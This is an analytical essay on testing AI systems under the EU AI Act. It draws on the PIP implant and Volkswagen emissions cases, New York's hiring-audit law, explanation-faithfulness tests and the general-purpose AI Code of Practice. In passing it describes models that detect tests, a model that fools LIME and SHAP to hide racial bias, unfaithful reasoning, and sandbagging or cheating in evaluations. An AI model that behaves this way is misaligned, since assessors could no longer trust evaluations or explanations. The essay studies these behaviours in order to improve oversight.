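Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

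The Court held that the law in force at the time gave notified bodies no general duty to do any of these things. They had to "take all the steps necessary" only when faced with evidence that a device might not comply. The Court also found that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but that national law governs when patients can claim damages from them.

The duty to act on evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a notified body that examines neither the products nor the invoices is unlikely to find any. It therefore depends on someone else to report a problem.

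#### The 2017 rules

A European Union recommendation of 2013 had already called on notified bodies to make unannounced audits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) turned this into an obligation and added tests of the product. Under the regulation as adopted, a notified body must:

- audit the manufacturer at least once every 12 months;
- make an unannounced audit at least once every five years and test samples from production or from the market;
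- for the highest risk class, test the materials essential to the device and, where appropriate, check that the quantities made or bought match the number of finished devices;
- suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if a sample differs from the documentation or the approved design.

The check on quantities is close to the one Schmitt wanted. If a company sells 10,000 implants but has bought only enough approved gel for 1,000, an auditor can see the problem without testing the gel.

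In December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing these rules by limiting unannounced audits to cases with a specific cause, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). This would bring back something close to the *Schmitt* rule for surprise visits. Notified bodies objected in an open letter in July 2026. In TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, the association's managing director warns that many defects would be found only after a suspicion arose or someone was harmed. The association's members earn money from audits, but the PIP case supports the argument. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

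#### What carries over to AI

The PIP case shows that an assessor of AI has to compare the documentation with the product on sale. PIP's production was so irregular that only an analysis of each implant could show which gel it contained. Software is easier to check in one respect, because a digital fingerprint can show in seconds whether a recruitment program's model is the one in the technical file. But the assessor would have to take the fingerprint from the version employers use, because a provider that runs the program on its own servers can replace the model at any time.

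The comparison fails because there is no approved composition for a neural network's weights. The approved gel had a known composition, and laboratories could test whether a substitute was weaker or more irritating. A matching fingerprint proves that the assessor has the right model but not that the model treats applicants fairly.

### Diesel cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a test of the product itself. Their software detected official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reported that roughly 482,000 cars in the United States were affected.

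Volkswagen's software recognised when a car was being tested from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's finding that these inputs "precisely track" the federal test procedure. Engineers could program the car to do this because the procedure was fixed and known in advance.

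The agency's own routine checks had not found the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel models, a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5. The researchers measured emissions on the road and in the laboratory, and the two sets of results did not match. Federal and Californian regulators then investigated. According to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement by the Californian regulator CARB, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used the software, after the two agencies had demanded an explanation.

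The US agency told carmakers that it would add checks for such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The EU introduced an on-road emissions test for new car types in 2017, alongside the laboratory test.

A predictable test may measure only how a product behaves during that test. This makes standards hard to write, because two assessors need the same method to reach the same verdict, but a test specified in every detail is easy to recognise. A standard could specify how assessors select and score the test cases while keeping the cases themselves secret. For the recruitment program, it might require assessors to use 500 applications that the provider has never seen, drawn from recent vacancies. Similarly, the 2017 medical device rules require the notified body to have a plan for surprise audits and forbid it from disclosing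 the plan to the manufacturer.

Like Volkswagen's software, some AI models can detect when they are being tested. But people at Volkswagen wrote that software to behave differently under test, so investigators could find the code and someone could admit what they had done. A neural network could learn to do the same without anyone intending it, and there would be nothing unusual in its source code.

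Real use is also harder to measure for a recruitment program than for a car. Researchers could obtain the cars and compare their nitrogen oxide emissions with a legal limit. The closest equivalent to a road test for a recruitment program is the log of its use by employers. Suppose the program rejects 20% of older applicants in the provider's test and 35% in the logs. The program may behave differently in use, or the employers may have had weaker applicants. An innocent explanation was much less plausible for the cars' emissions, where the discrepancy was a factor of 40.

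### New York's missing bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers since July 2023 to have their automated hiring tools independently audited for race and gender bias every year. Employers must publish the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The main measure is easy to calculate:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.70. Auditors treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, according to the information site AI Audits USA. Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, so it is much easier to test than Article 13's requirement that a system be "sufficiently transparent".

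*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports and 13 published notices to applicants, less than 5% in each case. The study did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because New York City's Local Law 144 gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether it covers their system. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist" a decision, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). An outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing uses no such tool, has decided that its tool only assists a little, or is ignoring the law.

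A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one compliance problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, AI Audits USA reports. Although these were only potential problems, the gap is too large to be explained by disagreement over a few borderline cases.

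The Comptroller said in a statement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer that published nothing was therefore less likely to be caught than one that published a bad audit. Under those conditions, fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day are a weak deterrent. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

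Even a well-defined audit requirement achieves little if companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them and nobody checks. The AI Act handles this better because providers must register even the Annex III systems they consider harmless, which gives authorities a list to start from. But if a provider wrongly decides that its product falls outside Annex III, the product won't appear on that list.

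However, the students could count New York's audits because employers had to publish them. The AI Act's test reports are not public, so students in Europe could not do the same count.

### When authorities tested the products

The inspections that followed the PIP scandal are a counterexample to these failures. In September 2010, Afssaps began inspecting the known manufacturers and distributors of silicone breast implants sold in France. Its inspectors collected implants and raw materials for laboratory tests and compared what they found with the companies' files.

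Two of the six manufacturers inspected received formal notices to comply. The agency drafted a decision against a third over major changes that the company had not reported to its notified body. The agency let the implants stay on the market once every company had made corrections or commitments. The inspections and tests continued until 2013, according to ANSM (2014). In 2014 the agency ordered one French and one South Korean company to stop selling their implants in France because they did not meet safety standards, The Local reported.

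The figure of one half comes from a group of only six, and these figures measure faults found rather than injuries prevented. The clearest gain in safety came from stopping PIP, which had sold an average of about 7,000 implants a year in France from 2007 to 2009. Those sales ended with the 2010 inspection. Laboratory tests then showed that PIP's gel increased the risk of rupture and leakage and was more irritating than the approved gel.

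Product testing can also miss faults. PIP samples had met the specifications in 2001, which was one reason the agency did not schedule another inspection. In 2010 the inspector took the samples himself, in triplicate, sealed them and made sure they reached the laboratory. The tests could confirm that newer implants lacked a protective layer, but they still could not confirm that PIP had made the shells from the approved material.

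An AI assessor could copy the better parts of this procedure by obtaining the recruitment program as an ordinary customer would and retesting it after updates. This would work well for accuracy, logging and stop functions, where the assessor can measure the result. It would work less well for the interpretation of scores, because there is no agreed test of whether users understand them, whereas the implant laboratories had established test methods.

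Documents remain useful if they come from people outside the company being inspected. PIP's suppliers, for example, had written the invoices that Schmitt wanted TÜV Rheinland to read. Afssaps recommended that inspectors use companies' accounts, match raw materials with finished products, and check what the materials cost. An AI assessor could similarly compare the technical file with contracts for training data, bills for computing time and complaints from employers. If the file describes 50,000 licensed CVs and the supplier's contract covers 5,000, the assessor has a reason to ask where the rest came from.

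## Do the standards contain verifiable criteria for interpretability?

In Article 13 of the AI Act, to "interpret" an output means to understand it well enough to use it correctly, whereas interpretability in AI research concerns how far a person can understand a model's inner workings. A recruiter can use a candidate's score of 82 correctly without knowing how the program calculated it.

The two senses are easy to confuse. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, applies the researchers' word to outputs instead of models in a section on the "interpretability of AI system outputs". In TS 6254, the specification on explainability, ISO/IEC define an interpretation as the result of a person understanding a rationale or a justification. A justification need not be the real reason for a decision, so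 a recruiter could interpret a score in this sense and still be wrong about how the program produced it.

Articles 13 and 14 of the Act don't specify whether an explanation has to match what happened inside the model. Article 13 requires information on explaining or interpreting outputs only "where applicable". Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to interpret outputs correctly, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) counts among the article's key requirements.

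However, Article 13(2), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the instructions for use to be "correct". Suppose the instructions for the recruitment program say that a panel beside each score shows the three factors that influenced it most. If other factors had more influence, the instructions are wrong. The Act may not require a provider to explain individual outputs, but it arguably requires a provider that does so to describe its explanations accurately. To enforce this, an assessor would need a test of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what caused the output.

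### What the standards offer an assessor

No published standard on AI transparency specifies both a method for testing the faithfulness of an explanation and the result the explanation must achieve, and the public drafts show no sign of doing so.

Among the published documents, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025) has some of the firmest wording. It requires providers to document the system's purpose and data sources, identify which events they log, and publish a measure of accuracy and the level the system should meet. It describes explicability as being able to "show your working", but its section on explanation methods only surveys them. A provider could document its data, publish its error rates, attach a panel that gives wrong explanations, and still conform. An annex proposes adding up "trust values" for a system's parts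 but leaves the metrics for further study.

The German standards body DIN describes its 2023 guide to explainability, DIN SPEC 92001-3, as "not a requirements specification". According to the Joint Research Centre, documents that contain only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. Even an excellent test in TS 6254 would therefore have no legal effect under the Act unless a harmonised standard made it a requirement.

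| Document | What it covers | Method for testing explanations | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN ISO/IEC 12792 | Types of information to disclose | None | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Ways of explaining a system, with about two pages on evaluating them | Guidance only | None that binds |
| DIN SPEC 92001-3 | Ways of explaining a system | Guidance only | None that binds |
| ETSI TS 104 224 | Documentation, logs and accuracy | None | None |
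| IEEE 7001 | Levels of transparency | Check that the system offers an explanation | Present or absent |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | None | None |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight, with a short clause on interpreting outputs | No separate clause on one | No sign of one in the headings |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | No public text | No public text |

The transparency draft, prEN 18229-2, could still add verifiable criteria for interpretability. Researchers have been testing explanations for years, and its drafters could build on that work.

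### How to test an explanation

#### Removing the features it names

The deletion test removes the features that an explanation names and measures how far the score falls:

drop(S) = f(x) − f(x without S)

Here x is the applicant's data, f(x) is the program's score and S is the set of features removed. Removing almost any feature may change the score a little, so the assessor also removes the same number of features at random and compares the two drops in score.

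In a hypothetical example, the program gives an applicant 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the explanation attributes the score to years of experience, degree subject and last job title. Removing those three features lowers the score by 0.45, to 0.35, while removing three random features lowers it by only 0.06, to 0.74. The named features therefore mattered more than the random ones.

They may still not be the three that mattered most, since another set might have caused a drop of 0.60. If the program uses 12 features, there are only 220 sets of three, and the assessor can try them all. If the program reads a 1,000-word CV and the explanation names three words, there are about 166 million sets, so the assessor can test only a sample.

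Removing a feature can also mislead, because it produces unnatural inputs. The assessor can't leave years of experience blank, because the program requires a number. Entering zero might describe a 50-year-old senior manager who has never worked. The training data contained no such person, so the score may fall because the input is strange, even if experience had little effect on the original score. Using a similar applicant's number is more realistic, but might leave the score at 0.62 and shrink the drop from 0.45 to 0.18. Two assessors would therefore need the same replacement rule to reach the same verdict.

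In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem by deleting the supposedly important pixels from the training images and retraining the classifier. Several popular methods were no better than random choice at finding important pixels. But retraining takes a lot of computation and produces a new model, while an assessor needs to know about the one on sale.

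#### Making a small change

A stability test changes the input slightly, for example by adding one month of experience, and checks whether the explanation stays the same. An applicant would have good reason to distrust an explanation that switched from "too little experience" to "wrong degree" because of one month.

Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good. A panel that displayed "experience, education and skills" for every applicant would be stable but useless. If the program treats applicants differently above a five-year threshold, a faithful explanation should change there.

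#### Comparing methods

An assessor can also run several explanation methods, such as LIME and SHAP, on the same output and count how many features the explanations have in common. LIME makes slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the score among the features by averaging how much the score changes when each feature is added, across every possible order of adding them.

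If SHAP lists experience, degree and job title while LIME lists experience, postcode and languages, they agree on one feature out of three. This should make a recruiter cautious, but it doesn't show which method is wrong, and they may measure slightly different things. Agreement wouldn't prove that the explanations are correct either, since both methods use artificial applicants and could produce the same error.

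#### Asking people to predict the model

If an explanation helps people understand a model, they should get better at predicting what it will do. An assessor could ask 60 recruiters which new applicants a shortlisting model will select, giving explanations of the model to only half of the recruiters. If those with explanations are right 74% of the time and the others 62%, the explanations probably helped.

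In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether five explanation methods helped people predict a model's output on text and tabular data. They found clear evidence of a benefit in only a few cases, one of which was LIME on tabular data. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. A standard that relied on a satisfaction survey would therefore not test whether explanations help people predict what a model will do.

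This test doesn't replace the deletion test, because a rule can predict a program's decisions without describing how it makes them.

### What went wrong with the popular methods

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. The researchers replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroyed what the classifier had learned, so a map of its reasons should have changed completely. Some maps did, but those from a method called Guided Backpropagation stayed much the same. They seemed to trace the edges in the image, whatever the classifier had learned.

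In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often identified different features as important. Many of the practitioners they asked resolved such conflicts with rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best. If a standard required only "an explanation", a provider could run all six methods and publish whichever result looked best.

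A provider can also manipulate the explanation. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) describes a model that judged real people by race alone. LIME and SHAP test a model with artificial inputs, which the model's software could usually recognise. It then switched to a harmless feature, much as Volkswagen's software reduced emissions when it detected a test. LIME's results ranked the harmless feature as the most important, and the method also worked on SHAP, though less completely. An assessor could defend against this by testing with realistic applicants, for instance by changing only the recorded race of real applicants and checking whether the decision changes.

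### True explanations that mislead

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) suggests that better algorithms would not solve the whole problem. In one example, a 32-year-old earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a nearby case in which the decision would have been different.

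The applicant might plan to save $5,000 a year for two years, assuming that being 34 won't matter and that having more than $14,000 won't hurt. With some models, both assumptions are false. The explanation was still correct, because the model would have approved someone with exactly the figures in it. It would pass a faithfulness test at that one point, yet the applicant could follow her plan and be refused again.

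As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose an "explanation card", which states the limits within which an explanation holds. In their example, based on German credit data, the advice to raise savings to 100 Deutschmarks stays valid for any higher amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. The card warns that a change in job or number of dependants may alter the decision.

This is an advance for assessors because the card contains a falsifiable claim. An assessor could generate 1,000 applicants within the stated range and check that the model approves all of them. The test has an object, a property, a method and a pass criterion, and none of the standards provides all four for explanations. However, the cards are new, and Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether they reduce misunderstandings, which they leave to future work.

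#### When SHAP values mean what they seem to mean

SHAP values have a similar problem. Suppose a program adds 20 points for a degree, but only for applicants who also have five years' experience. If an applicant with both is compared with one who has neither, SHAP assigns 10 points to the degree and 10 to the experience. A recruiter would naturally conclude that the applicant would lose 10 points without the degree, but they would lose all 20.

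The natural reading is right only if the model is additive, meaning that each feature contributes separately and the score is the sum. A model may be roughly additive for applicants who resemble each other, even if it isn't for everyone. Günther and colleagues prove a limit on the error in such a group:

mean squared error ≤ d² × ε

Here d is the number of features, and ε is the most that any SHAP value varies, on average, because of features other than its own. With 10 features and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 features and the same ε, the limit rises to 0.25, or a typical error of up to 0.5, which is too loose to be useful. The actual error may be much smaller, and a provider can estimate it directly.

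Their card for SHAP shows this in a plot. For the 50 patients most similar to the one in question, it marks the largest and smallest change in the prediction as age varies. If the gap between them is wide, a doctor shouldn't use the SHAP values to predict what a change in age would do. The card doesn't give a numerical limit for the gap, so a standard would still have to set one or leave the judgement to the doctor.

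#### Two opposite verdicts on SHAP

Two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether SHAP satisfies the AI Act. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten explanation methods on properties such as faithfulness and stability, then weighted the scores by how strongly they think each article requires each property. SHAP came first for Articles 13 and 14 with 0.84 out of 1, ahead of a related method with 0.70. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a provider that relies on SHAP rankings from a single model fails Article 13 whenever features are correlated.

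They disagree mainly because they mean different things by "stability". Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP four out of five because its values are usually stable for a fixed model and input. *The Attribution Impossibility* is about stability when a company retrains the model. Age and experience, for example, tend to rise together, so one training run may produce a model that relies on age, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on experience. A ranking of features that stays the same is wrong about one of these models, unless it is incomplete and doesn't rank age against experience. In such cases, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

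The mathematical point is useful, but the legal conclusion goes too far. Article 13 doesn't require a ranking of features, and a recruiter uses one trained model at a time. If that model relies on age, the recruiter needs to know, even if another training run would have produced a different result. The paper's practical advice is better: providers should disclose in the technical documentation which pairs of features are likely to swap places in the ranking.

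The scores in the other paper are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Sovrano and colleagues found no general metrics for these properties, so they read the literature and assigned marks from 1 to 5 by judgement. They got first estimates from ChatGPT and then changed every one. The ranking didn't change when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this doesn't test the marks. They rightly say that the scores don't prove compliance. An assessor couldn't fail a product on these scores, because another panel of experts might mark it differently.

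### Can language models explain themselves?

If the recruitment program runs on a large language model, it can generate its own explanation, such as "This applicant has strong leadership experience." The explanation is usually easy to follow, so it would probably do well in a comprehension test even if it were false.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

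Both models are old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current products, but the test would also work well for recruitment. An assessor could add "The hiring manager knows this applicant" to 500 applications, find those whose scores rise, and count how many of their explanations mention the note. This method resembles the deletion test but avoids its main weakness, because an application with such a note is a natural input.

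The test covers only the causes that the assessor thinks to plant. A model's explanations might reliably include the influence of a manager's note but always omit that the model scores applicants from certain postcodes higher. A good result therefore wouldn't show that the explanations are faithful in general, although a bad one would be strong evidence that they aren't.

### Should standards require faithfulness tests now?

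The best reason to act now is that otherwise, when the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, a provider could add a panel of plausible but false reasons to its product, and an assessor would have no agreed way to show that they were false. Some tests can be used before researchers settle the theory. For example, a method fails if it produces the same explanation for a trained model and a random one. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) accepts that mature, shared methods for AI are still emerging, but argues that reproducible technical checks can already give assessors stable evidence of conformity.

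The tests themselves, however, are not fully reliable. Richard Tomsett and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020) that common measures of faithfulness could be inconsistent, so the ranking of explanation methods depended on the measure. Providers would also adapt to whichever test a standard required. A company could search for the three features whose removal lowers the score most and present them as the explanation. It would do very well in the deletion test, partly because the search would favour removals that produce the most unrealistic applicants.

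Sceptics can point to documentation as one alternative. The provider states what the score predicts and how often it is wrong, and admits that it can't reliably explain individual scores. This is honest and cheap, but it doesn't help anyone find out why the program rejected a particular applicant.

The other is to use models that people can read, as Cynthia Rudin (2019) advocates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. If a program adds 10 points for a degree and three for each year of experience, its formula is the explanation, so no separate explanation can misrepresent the model. Rudin argues that such models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. That could well be true of credit scoring, but it is much less likely for a program that reads free-text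 CVs. A standard could hardly make simple models compulsory, since the European Commission's standardisation request describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based". It could encourage them, however, for example by exempting readable models from the deletion test.

The request ties standards to the state of the art, meaning accepted good practice. Comparing an explanation with random features, or a trained model with a randomised one, has a reasonable claim to qualify because both tests are simple and researchers have used them for years. So do experiments with a control group, which are routine in many fields. Explanation cards probably don't qualify yet, and no particular faithfulness score does, because there is no accepted figure for how faithful an explanation should be. The request also requires drafters to cover a range of technical options where they cannot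 deal with every intended purpose, so a standard need not rely on a single test.

A sensible first clause would apply only to providers that offer explanations. It could require them to run the deletion test on at least 500 realistic cases, with a specified replacement rule, and to publish the result. Deleting the named features would have to cause a larger average drop than deleting random ones, with the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference above zero. Unlike a 90% pass mark for comprehension, zero isn't arbitrary, because an explanation that does no better than chance contains no useful information about what mattered.

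The clause sets a very low bar, though, and would remove only the worst products. If the average advantage over random features were only 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.30, the interval for 500 cases would run from about 0.02 to 0.08 and the explanations would pass.

It would also give providers a reason to drop their explanations, because a program without an explanation panel has nothing to test. To limit this, the standard could require every provider to run the comprehension test and state prominently in the instructions whether the program explains individual scores. An employer could then choose between a program whose explanations had passed a weak test and one that offered no explanations.

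## What must developers of general-purpose models document and open to inspection?

If the recruitment program runs on another company's large language model, the two providers have separate duties under the Act. The program is a high-risk system, so its provider has to meet the requirements that JTC 21's standards will cover. The language model is a general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and be built into many systems, so its provider's duties fall under Articles 53 and 55.

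Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build it into their own products ("downstream providers"), have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information, as Mishcon de Reya explains. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

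Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

### Why JTC 21 is not writing standards for these models

The Commission's 2025 request for standards covers only high-risk systems. The Act also allows it to request standards for general-purpose models, but it had not done so by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to try out a code of practice first, and that companies might have no standards until at least 2030.

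Article 55 already requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes it difficult to compare different assessors' results. Both points weigh against delaying standards, although there is a reasonable case for waiting, because a test that is difficult for today's models may be trivial by the time a standard is ready.

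For now, providers have the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk, and its chairs assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers.

### The model documentation form

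The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the eight headings of the form included in the transparency chapter. The table's last column shows what Annex XII of the Act requires providers to tell downstream providers.

| Heading | What it covers | Must downstream providers get it? |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Names of the provider and model, evidence of authenticity, release date | Yes, at least the release date |
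| Model properties | Architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output, design choices | Yes, except the design choices |
| Distribution and licences | How customers can get the model, and on what terms | Yes |
| Use | Intended tasks, acceptable use policy, how to build the model into a system | Yes |
| Training process | Methods, main decisions and the reasons for them | No |
| Data for training, testing and validation | Type, origin, selection, amount, checks for bias | Only type, origin and curation |
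| Computing resources | Amount of computation and training time | No |
| Energy consumption | Energy for training and use | No |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask for any item on the form. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. According to the *Model Documentation Form*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose. Downstream providers receive the items meant for them without having to ask. The public has no right to see the form.

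The form would help the recruitment software company choose a model and connect to it. It would help much less in explaining a score of 82, because it describes how the provider built the model and has no heading for what the model learned.

### What the safety and security chapter requires

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

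#### Evaluations without a pass mark

Before release, the provider must test the model for each risk. The tests must be accurate and reproducible, and their results must reflect how the model behaves outside them. Testers must also bring out the model's full abilities, for instance by giving it tools, and minimise the chance that it deliberately underperforms.

The code requires each provider to define its own "systemic risk tiers" and does not set the result a model must achieve. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that the final version would probably contain no performance indicators.

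Suppose a provider decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 52%. An assessor could repeat the test and confirm the 52%. But the code does not determine whether the limit should have been 50%, or whether eight points is an "appropriate" safety margin. The provider has to justify both choices, and the AI Office has to decide whether to accept the justification.

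The code sets a higher bar for the "state of the art" than the standards do. JTC 21 uses the term to mean accepted good practice, which need not include experimental research. The code defines it as "the forefront of relevant research", beyond best practice, and requires evaluations to be at least that good. If a new way of examining a model's internals proved clearly better at finding a risk, the AI Office could argue that signatories must use it, even before it becomes routine.

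#### Access to the model's internals

Evaluation teams must get adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", access to "model activations, gradients, logits". Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. Gradients show how a small change to the model or its input would change the result, and logits are the raw scores from which a language model picks its next word. Teams should also get the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

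Under Annex VII, a notified body can see a high-risk system's parameters only as a last resort. The code improves on this by treating access to a model's internals as an ordinary resource for evaluators, but it doesn't specify when such access is appropriate or how evaluators should use it.

The chapter never uses the word "interpretability". It lists a "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of risk. It also suggests using written reasoning that is representative of the model's "inner workings" to make evaluations more accurate, but includes no test of whether it is representative. Chen and colleagues' experiment with hints shows why such a test would be useful.

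#### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators must also test the model before release. One of two exceptions covers models at least as safe as a model that was already assessed or was on sale before the code. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. This condition should exclude most new frontier models.

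The second exception applies if the provider can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The provider may then go ahead without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty and explain to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluators. This exception could matter more than the first, since the Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can do this work.

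After release, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safety measures. This list does not mention activations or gradients, so evaluators may be able to query the model but not examine its internal computations. The provider must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

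#### Model reports

A provider must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report. In the report, the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report also includes the evaluation results, any available reports by outside evaluators, and a description of the access they had. For its most capable models, a provider must generally update the report at least every six months.

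The provider must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is a small number. If a model cheated in 5% of test runs, the chance that five random samples would all miss it is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

It would take 59 samples to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. The AI Office can ask for more, and the provider must include any runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk. But the provider draws the samples, so the AI Office can't be sure they are random. It could solve this by asking for a numbered list of all runs and picking the samples from it.

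### What a signature is worth

The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But following it does not give a presumption of conformity, a benefit the Commission calls "unique to harmonised standards" in its questions and answers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrongly writes that following the code gives this presumption.

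When a provider follows a cited standard, an authority has to disprove conformity. Following the code gives a provider good evidence of compliance, but the AI Office does not have to presume that it complies. In practice the difference may be small, because the Commission has endorsed the code and would find it awkward to punish a provider for following it. The Commission is more likely to dispute whether the provider really followed the code.

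The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which had announced in 2025 that it would not sign, was not listed, nor were the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies that offer their models in the EU without signing are still subject to Articles 53 and 55, but have to demonstrate compliance in another way.

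### What the AI Office can demand

Providers of new general-purpose models have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can now:

- request documents and information (Article 91);
- evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92);
- require a provider to reduce risks, or restrict or withdraw a model (Article 93);
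- fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

The European Commission can evaluate a model to assess compliance when the information it has obtained is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. The Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and possibly more.

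The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. This is useful because a company that could see the test questions might train its next model on them. The Commission may appoint independent experts for the work, and must consider any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months.

These powers remove most of the legal obstacles to examining a frontier model's internals, but like Annex VII they don't supply a method.

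#### The first requests

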